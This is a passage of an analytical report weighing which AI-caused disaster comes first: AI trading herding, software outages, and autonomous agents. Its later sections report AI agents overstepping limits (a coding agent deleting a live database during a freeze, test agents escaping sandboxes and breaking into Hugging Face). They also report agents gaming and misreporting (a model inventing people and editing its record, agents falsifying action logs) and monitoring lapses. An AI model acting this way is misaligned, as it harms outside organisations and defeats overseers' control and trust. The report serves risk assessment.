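| Automatic freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started after the headline because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price. The automatic freeze worked much better because it reacts to a sharp fall within one minute and doesn't wait for a language model's output.

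Giving the agents a common safeguard, an order to sell automatically after a 3% loss, made things far worse. With these orders in place, 400 of 450 shocks turned into falls of more than half, through the same chain of triggers as in the five-fund example. A loss limit helps a crowded market only if it makes an agent stop trading.

The simulation probably overstates the danger from today's agents. It gave every agent the same four-minute interval, and when Wang and Saxena let the interval vary between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents still did so in 97%. The simulated share was also thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, a crash took 1,500 agents, or about 1% of the AI-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. Those 1,500 would all have to own the same share and use the same model.

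Even then, the lasting losses would be modest. The customers of the 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings, or about $620,000. At that rate, customers would need to hold about $19 billion in the affected shares to lose $1 billion. That is roughly $128,000 for each of Robinhood's 150,000 or so accounts. So although agents working for small investors could crash a single share, a serious disaster would probably require large funds to trade the same way.

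### Do AI traders herd?

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists seems to be evidence against this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a 2009 study in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private hint about the value and could see what earlier traders had done, so they could herd by ignoring the hint and following the crowd. The models acted in line with their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their hints in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) similarly found that AI traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did and didn't produce large bubbles.

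These results are compatible with the simulated crash. Hansen and Lee's traders had different private hints, so a model that trusted its own hint acted independently. Wang and Saxena's agents nearly all saw the same headline, and they sold together without copying anyone. AI may therefore make bubbles less likely while making sudden crashes caused by false news more likely. The models in the Federal Reserve study are old. They also became somewhat more willing to follow others when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise profit.

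Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found both effects in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first asked seven models to trade in 64 situations and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remainder was more similar among more capable models. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, so using several suppliers may not reduce the similarity much.

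A little algebra explains why this matters. Let σ² be the variance of what remains in one agent's trades, and ρ the average correlation between agents. The variance of the average across N agents is then

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only part of the variance shrinks as agents join the market. Ross and colleagues estimated the variance of one agent (σ²) at 0.021 and the part that doesn't shrink at 0.010. Nearly half of the variance would therefore remain however many agents joined, whereas only 1% would remain with 100 independent agents.

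Shared behaviour isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight false comments per round, claiming that the official estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI agents did all the trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone. But the evidence linking capability to similarity comes from only seven models, and real traders don't all read the same comments.

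AI traders can also all learn to trade less aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated traders that learn by trial and error and have some information about an asset's value. The simulated traders earned higher profits than competition would allow, without any agreement or communication. In some markets, each trader learned to limit its trades because aggressive trading provoked the others to trade aggressively too. In others, the traders gave up on aggressive strategies after a few unlucky results, a bias that *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls "artificial stupidity".

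Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement or an intention. His objection to the word "collusion" is reasonable, but the behaviour still makes prices less informative and shares harder to trade. This gradual harm is not a disaster, though it could make a later crash worse. When Wang and Saxena halved the number of bargain hunters in their simulated market, 400 agents deepened the 2010-style crash to 31.6%.

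### What central banks expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms using similar models or data could herd, taking the same positions and then having to sell together. It also described how a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause more of it. Market participants had earlier told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that herding and market concentration were the top risks of generative AI.

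The committee did not think this was happening yet. One of its members, Jonathan Hall, told Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden made the same judgment the following April. But in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she wrote that the risk could rise quickly because firms intended to use more advanced AI.

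By the summer, cyberattacks had become the main worry. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the dangers of AI trading and payments as less immediate than cyber risk and in some cases more speculative. Trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for research, coding and other low-risk work. In the Bank's survey of the financial industry, taken before the newest models came out, 82% of respondents put a cyberattack among their top five risks. The report also cites an IMF analysis of how an AI-enabled attack could spread through technology that many firms share.

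Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In August he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the board's summary of the letter (Financial Stability Board, 2026), he called the effect of the most advanced AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern". The board didn't mention herding by trading models in its summary. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* reports that Bailey told firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once.

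The letter weakens the case for a trading disaster coming first, because these authorities can see more of what banks and funds are doing than outside commentators can. Banks could still easily be the first victims, but of an attack rather than a trading failure. Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate also concerned an attack. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) describes an AI company's chief executive who also fears hackers and advises people to keep a few weeks' spending in cash.

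The authorities could still be missing something, because the Bank's evidence is about trading firms, while Robinhood's agents work for individual customers. Central banks are also only starting to test how AI portfolio managers behave together, through *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026). Individual firms may not be ready either, since Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for AI.

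In his letter, Bailey also warned about investors who borrow heavily to buy expensive shares in AI companies. Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy* quotes his concern that AI companies' investments in one another could make a fall worse. Such a crash could cost trillions of dollars. But it would come from people's beliefs about AI companies' profits, so it would not count as AI-caused in this report unless AI systems did much of the damage.

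### Losses that disappear by the evening

Many market losses reverse too quickly to count as disasters. In the five-fund example, the company lost $1.8 billion in market value. If the price returned to $100 that afternoon, the funds would have lost only about $53 million, and whoever bought their shares would have gained the same amount.

The $1 billion threshold should count only losses that somebody still bears after prices have recovered, which rules out most flash crashes. If temporary losses counted, events that few people would call serious disasters would meet it. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The false tweet of 2013 caused paper losses 60 times as large, partly because automated systems traded on it.

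A bank run can bring down even a healthy bank, because banks lend out or invest most of their deposits and cannot repay everyone at once. A bank that has to sell its investments quickly may fail before their prices recover. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next. The British government's register of national risks includes a cyberattack that overwrites financial records, according to The Record. Repairs could take years, and people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money from many banks.

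Payment failures can also do lasting damage, because a business that can't pay its staff or suppliers may permanently lose work. The Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that if many banks relied on the same AI models, an outage could stop them from making urgent payments.

These examples show that a financial disaster could last, but they begin with an attack or a breakdown, not with trading models that behave alike. Herding could cause a bank run if AI agents managed people's savings and many of them moved deposits after the same false report. That would require agents that can move money on their own, and Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants still used agents mainly for recommendations, while people made the payments.

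## The case that the first disaster is an accident in software or control systems

A bad software update can also stop a bank's payments, without any attack or panic. People who expect the first disaster to be an accident point out that AI now writes a large share of new software, that reviewers can't keep up with it, and that one faulty change can reach millions of machines within an hour.

Suppose a company's programmers make 1,000 changes a week, and 20 contain a serious fault. Reviewers catch 19 of them. Then AI triples the number of changes, and the same share contain a serious fault, so 60 are faulty. Reviewers now have a third as much time for each change, and if they catch only 80% of the faults, 12 reach customers each week instead of one.

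AI can also cause accidents without writing any of the faulty code, when people rush to repair the security flaws it finds. Investigators need to know where faulty lines came from to show that AI wrote them, but to blame AI for a hurried repair, they need to know which flaw the repair was for, who found it, and which tests the installers skipped.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to its software on Windows computers. The software had 20 pieces of data, but the update made it look for a 21st, so it tried to read memory past the end of that data and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, or less than 1% of all Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one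 at a time.

Parametrix, a company that insures against such outages, estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million. An ordinary programming mistake had therefore done more than five times the damage needed to count as a serious disaster. After its own investigation, CrowdStrike blamed mismatched code and inadequate testing and did not mention AI.

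### Four outages in six days

The outages of November 2026 began on Thursday the 12th, when Microsoft's email and workplace services failed in more than 70 countries for almost 24 hours. *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) put the number of affected users at more than 450 million.

The cause was a bug in an update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to services such as Outlook. The bug did no visible harm for more than three months. Then, according to Microsoft (2026), three ordinary events coincided: planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic reached its peak.

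Under that load, the bug used up a server's memory and processing power. Automatic systems sent the server's traffic to the next healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding within two hours. Whenever engineers got a server running again, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) says Microsoft started installing a fix 15 hours after noticing the problem.

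On Friday the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt since September 11, 2001. Its network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports. Equipment was trying to connect about 1,000 times every four to five seconds, and the network recovered only after the contractor L3Harris blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

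The companies and officials involved still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blamed two incompatible types of router and said a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made the problem worse. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on December 1 that the cause was a new router badly installed on a flawed fibre line, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, says the device worked exactly as its installer had configured it, according to Burke's *L3Harris Technologies* (2026). The Transportation Department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

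The following Monday, a software bug at Chase kept customers of Chase and Wells Fargo from accessing their money. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received about 90,000 American reports about Chase, more than twice as many as for any other US bank outage that year.

News broke on Tuesday that the NSA's classified internal network was failing. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, the trouble arose during "scheduled routine maintenance" and its most important systems kept working. The network was working only intermittently, and the agency staggered employees' arrival times so that tens of thousands of people would not all log in at once. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces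 unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes one person as saying the network had been unstable for weeks.

The Microsoft outage could easily have cost $1 billion, which is only about $2.20 for each of the 450 million users. This is only a guess, because much of the delayed work got done later. The air traffic failure probably came close to the $1 billion threshold too. At Delta's 2024 rate of about $71,000 per cancelled flight, 12,462 cancellations would cost airlines about $890 million, not counting passengers' losses.

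### What AI had to do with them

Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, blamed the outages on a rush to repair flaws that AI had discovered. He said the evidence pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, which were straining under the pace of change. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government had "zero evidence" that the outages were connected. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), which quotes both men, found no indication that AI was involved in any of the outages.

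Warner's explanation fits the NSA outage best. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to repairs of PHP. In August, researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, so AI may have started the chain of events that took down the network. But Clayton's remark does not establish that the NSA was repairing those flaws or that it was hurrying.

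| Outage | Immediate cause | Did AI write the fault? | Was it a hurried repair of a flaw AI had found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 12–13 | Bug in a July update | Unknown | No sign of it |
| US air traffic, November 13 | New router flooded the network | No sign of it | No, L3Harris was replacing old equipment |
| Chase, November 16 | Software bug | Unknown | Unknown |
| NSA, November 17 | Maintenance linked to PHP repairs | Unknown | Plausible |

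The air traffic failure is the clearest case against AI's involvement, because the same contractor had caused the same kind of failure without AI 17 years earlier. In 2009, an FAA outage delayed 820 flights, and the inspector general blamed a router that a technician from Harris had set up wrongly. Harris later became part of L3Harris.

The Microsoft case is harder to judge. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's projects, and the share has presumably risen since. Judging from that base rate alone, there is a fair chance that AI wrote some of the faulty July update. If Microsoft confirmed this, the outage could count as the first serious AI disaster. Human programmers write such bugs too, but the outage would probably not have happened at roughly the same time without AI, because a different programmer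 would probably have made a different mistake.

Causation is less clear for hurried repairs. AI has roughly doubled the number of recorded flaws. If it has also doubled the number of repairs, and each repair is as likely as before to break something, AI would account for about half of the outages that repairs cause. Any particular outage would then be a borderline case under the but-for test. It might meet the test if haste makes each repair riskier. Such an outage would be closer to a structural failure than to an ordinary accident, since the researchers who found the flaw, the people who fixed it and the people who installed the fix could all have acted reasonably.

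The timing of the four outages is weak evidence for a common cause. Mark Giles, whose company runs Downdetector, told Gioino that it looked like a coincidence. The site records a little more than one large outage a week on average, and it counted four that week. If outages occur independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, a week with four or more should occur once or twice a year, and there were three such weeks in the past year. Outages in Downdetector's American and British data have also become rarer since about 2022, apart from the pandemic years.

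That decline is the best evidence against the argument. AI's share of new code grew enormously over those years, and if AI were making software much less reliable, consumers should have noticed. But Downdetector's data don't show what caused an outage, and its definition of a large outage (more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day) puts Chase's in the same category as Microsoft's, which drew nearly 3.9 million reports. The worst outages could therefore have grown larger even as the number of outages fell.

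### Is AI-written code worse?

In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks that could be done securely or insecurely. The models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases, and larger and newer models did no better than others. When Veracode repeated the exercise in the spring of 2026, the average rate had barely changed. Veracode did not give the same tasks to people, so the study doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

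In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI as in those written by people alone. The ratio may be too high, because the company profits from worries about bad code and programmers may use AI for different kinds of work than they do alone.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University dealt with part of that problem by following about 800 open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, and comparing them with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded within months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and stayed up. The code also became more complex, which makes later mistakes harder to find. Google's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers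 similarly found that teams that used more AI released software faster but less reliably.

These studies consistently point to more faults, but they mostly cover models from 2024 and 2025, and today's models are far better programmers. They also measure the code before or soon after people accept it, while a disaster requires a fault that survives every later check. Newer models may make fewer mistakes per line, but if companies review their code less as a result, serious mistakes may still get through more often.

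Coding agents have also caused damage directly in a few documented cases. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a software investor's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to make no changes during a freeze. The investor recovered the data. The case is also relevant to agents that exceed their instructions.

Amazon had a similar problem that December. The Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a cloud service, and that the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. This caused a 13-hour interruption to the service, which customers in part of China used to track their spending. Amazon called it a user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than he should have and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

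Amazon's online shop also had a series of failures in early 2026. Amazon said that none involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI at all. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal page. As in Minab, old information became more dangerous once software presented it as a current recommendation.

None of these cases came close to a $1 billion loss, but they show that companies give agents enough access to destroy live systems, and that a company can describe the result as human error even when an agent chose the destructive step.

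### AI in control rooms

Accidents in operational technology are more likely to kill people. The best precedent is the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An alarm program at an Ohio power company had stopped working unnoticed, so operators didn't realise that their lines were failing one after another. Investigators traced the alarm failure to a bug that appeared only when two parts of the program tried to change the same data at the same time. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and a later study estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. It therefore passed both thresholds for a serious disaster, though overgrown trees and poor communication between companies contributed to it along with the software fault.

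AI could make such a failure more likely by misinforming operators about the state of their equipment, or by acting on wrong information itself. In December 2025 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain and several other allied countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology. They warned that a model can become less accurate as a plant's equipment and conditions change, that false alarms can distract operators, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to manage without it. They also noted that suppliers are building AI into equipment, so an operator may acquire it without planning to.

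The agencies' firmest advice was that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems, and that humans should remain responsible for those decisions. They also advised operators to ask first whether they need AI at all, and then to make sure that the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. Utilities do not have to follow this advice.

Gartner, a consultancy, predicted in February 2026 that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Wam Voster, a Gartner analyst, said the next great infrastructure failure might come from a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal rather than a hacker. He argued that modern models are so complex that even their developers can't always predict what a small change in settings will do.

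Voster's mechanism is plausible, but his date deserves little weight. Gartner published no probability with this forecast, and it sells advice to the companies it is warning. The forecast also sets no minimum size, so an afternoon-long rail shutdown in a G20 country would arguably fulfil it, even if losses fell far short of $1 billion.

### Do staged rollouts and manual overrides work?

Engineers have known for decades that updates go wrong, and they have two standard protections. In a staged rollout, a company installs a change on a few machines, watches them, and continues only if they work. A manual override lets people switch off the automatic system and run the equipment by hand. If both worked reliably, a faulty change would reach only a few machines, and a person would take over from a faulty controller before anyone got hurt.

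The CrowdStrike failure supports this objection. CrowdStrike did not release that type of update in stages, and a trial on a few thousand machines would have exposed the fault within minutes. The company has since introduced staged releases.

Microsoft rolled out its changes in stages, but its servers still failed. The July update passed load tests, which concentrated on older machines with fewer processor cores, while the bug did the most damage on newer ones. The update then ran worldwide without trouble until the three conditions coincided on an unusual day in November. A staged rollout catches faults that appear quickly, but it can't catch one that depends on rare conditions months later. By then, undoing recent updates had no effect because the fault was months old. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system among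 the causes.

Staging a rollout limits how many machines receive a change, but it offers little protection if one machine can disrupt all the others. *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop* (Moon, 2026) reports that the FAA had already installed 68 of the routers and disabled them after the failure. L3Harris was adding just one more, at a remote radio site in Arkansas, but the network connected that site to the rest of the country.

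Manual overrides worked better. The ground stop was one, since officials kept planes on the ground rather than send them into airspace with an unreliable network. Microsoft's customers used telephones and paper, and the NSA had backup centres around the country. These measures kept people safe and essential work going, but they did little to reduce financial losses. The first disaster of this kind is therefore more likely to meet the threshold for financial losses than the one for deaths.

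An override also depends on people who notice the problem and know what to do. The Ohio operators in 2003 could have acted, but their screens didn't show them that anything was wrong. American water utilities kept running after July's attacks because their staff still knew how to operate them by hand. A plant that has let AI run its pumps for ten years may have nobody left with that skill, and nobody would notice the loss until the AI failed.

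## The case that autonomous agents cause the first disaster

Unlike a faulty controller, which causes harm by doing its job badly, an agent can also cause harm while doing its job well, if it breaks into someone else's computers to help it finish. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outsiders' systems during tests, although nobody had intended them to.

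In his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei based a forecast on the OpenAI incident. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, more than 100 times the threshold for a serious disaster.

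Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do but gave no probability that one would do it. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei also gave few details of how it would happen. His argument seems to need four premises: agents are skilled enough to break into well-defended systems, many copies of them exist, the copies can work together, and the companies that run them fail to contain them. The OpenAI incident is the main evidence for all four.

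### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking ability by giving an agent software with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In early July, OpenAI was running the test on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do.

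Some of the agents' 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, escaped their test environment, and found one another on an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

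Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

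The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would reject any answer they had got by cheating, and they hoped to find out on Hugging Face how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for other internal services, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, and by July 19 they had full control of one computer cluster there. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers'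 data.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff got an alert on July 19 and linked the company's agents to the break-in the next day, nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. No one had stopped the tests despite earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff looked into similar activity and advised that the test could continue.

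### A British test and four break-ins by Claude

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, had a similar surprise two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

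In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

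Claude models had already broken into real systems in Anthropic's own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment at an outside company and reports that the models were again running without their hacking safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found the same four incidents.

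The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Biased reasoning here means reading the evidence selectively in favour of what the model is already doing. Whether these tendencies amount to misalignment is disputed.

Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs amount to one in 47,000. In the British test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of its actions belonged to a single long effort. The two rates differ by a factor of about 10,000. They measure slightly different things, because Anthropic counted break-ins and AISI counted any unrequested action against outsiders. AISI was also testing a stronger model on a hard task with internet access. But the gap is so large that neither rate is much of a guide to how agents behave in ordinary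 use.

### Skill, numbers, teamwork and containment

There is strong evidence that the agents were skilled. They found and used flaws that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew about. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face is an unusually exposed target, though, because it processes files that strangers upload. The internet consists of very different networks and technologies, and Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security firm, thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by breaking into just a few widely used software providers.

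Dhamani is probably right about the whole internet, but that matters little for which disaster comes first, because the event would still be a serious disaster if Amodei's damage figure were 100 times too high. Madduluri's version requires flaws in software that many organisations share, the kind that GovAI's researchers call elite exploits. People working with AI can already find some of these. Sabin cites a New York Times report that researchers at the firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking anything.

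The premise about numbers depends on what agents cost to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization (not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos), pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs computing power for as long as it works. He called that need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

The cost of computing limits how many agents can run. If an agent cost $10 an hour, seven hundred agents working for three days would cost about $500,000, which a successful criminal gang could afford. An agent for each of a million hijacked computers would cost $240 million a day, which nobody could pay for long. But the hijacked computers wouldn't each need an agent, because a few hundred agents could write ordinary malicious software to control them. Cost also restrains agents only if whoever pays for the computing monitors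 how it is used. In July OpenAI was paying, and it took 11 days to notice what the agents were doing.

A swarm that runs on its developer's computers has one large weakness, because the developer can turn it off. OpenAI began stopping the test runs soon after the alert. To create the persistent botnet that Amodei fears, the agents would have to get their model running somewhere else or leave behind software that works without it.

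The agents' teamwork surprised specialists. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the message board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget when its own budget was running out. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor gave out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents divided those assignments further. Some agents ran experiments because the results would help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

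The agents did not always cooperate. Some ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One agent hesitated for the same reason, then carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to collaborate, so other companies' agents might cooperate less. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

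Containment failed in every case, and the people running the tests were slow to find out.

| Episode | Began | Testers noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 8 | July 19 | Theft of credentials, code and limited internal data |
| AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | August | Unauthorized access to an outside system |

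These incidents happened more because nobody was watching than because the available tools were inadequate. OpenAI had software that monitors the reasoning its models write out as they work, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI stopped everything within an hour of its first alert. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against a user's intention, and the agents did not manage to disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of them. Future agents may succeed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials meant to fool the automated grader, not people, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed more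 convincing ones.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The fourth premise is therefore weaker than it was in July, at least for OpenAI.

### How far the harm falls short

The October 2026 theft from Binance and the strike on Minab did enormous harm, but AI's part in them is uncertain. The agents chose their harmful acts themselves, which passes the strictest test of causation, and the break-ins would not have happened without them. But the break-ins did too little harm to count as a disaster.

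The loss at Hugging Face was probably a small fraction of $1 billion. Clément Delangue, its chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Even if that request for help were treated as an estimate of the damage, it would be only a tenth of the threshold. OpenAI's costs may have been higher, because it paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. But the company chose to delay this work, partly because of what its next model could do, so the delay is hard to count as damage from the break-in.

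For the next incident to cause $1 billion in losses, the agents would most likely have to get into a company whose software runs on many other companies' machines. The total would reach $1 billion if 10,000 businesses each lost $100,000. Agents have already come close to such targets. Researchers linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a code library that much other software uses (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*). At Hugging Face, the agents altered a private code repository, though none of the changes reached the company's users.

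To cause a disaster, an agent with access would also have to break something. July's agents were looking for information about a test, and people who steal information usually try to leave systems running. Nothing known about the agents suggests that they wanted to destroy anything, but they could still do so by mistake. On July 4, before the Hugging Face attack, so many agents were using one of OpenAI's internal services that it stopped working. CrowdStrike's faulty update, also an accident, cost large American companies $5.4 billion. An agent with CrowdStrike's access to millions of machines could make the same kind of error while trying to do something else.

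Like any cyberattack, one by an autonomous agent would have to cause a long power cut or disable hospitals to kill 50 people. The known episodes give little reason to expect agents to do that soon.

### Safeguards off, impossible tasks

Many security professionals were unimpressed by Amodei's forecast. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show the steps in between. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) accepted that AI is making real advances in offensive hacking but urged colleagues to keep the incident in perspective, because such advances often turn out differently than people expect. Robert Lee of Dragos made a similar complaint, that the catastrophes AI leaders warn about distract from attacks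 already under way.

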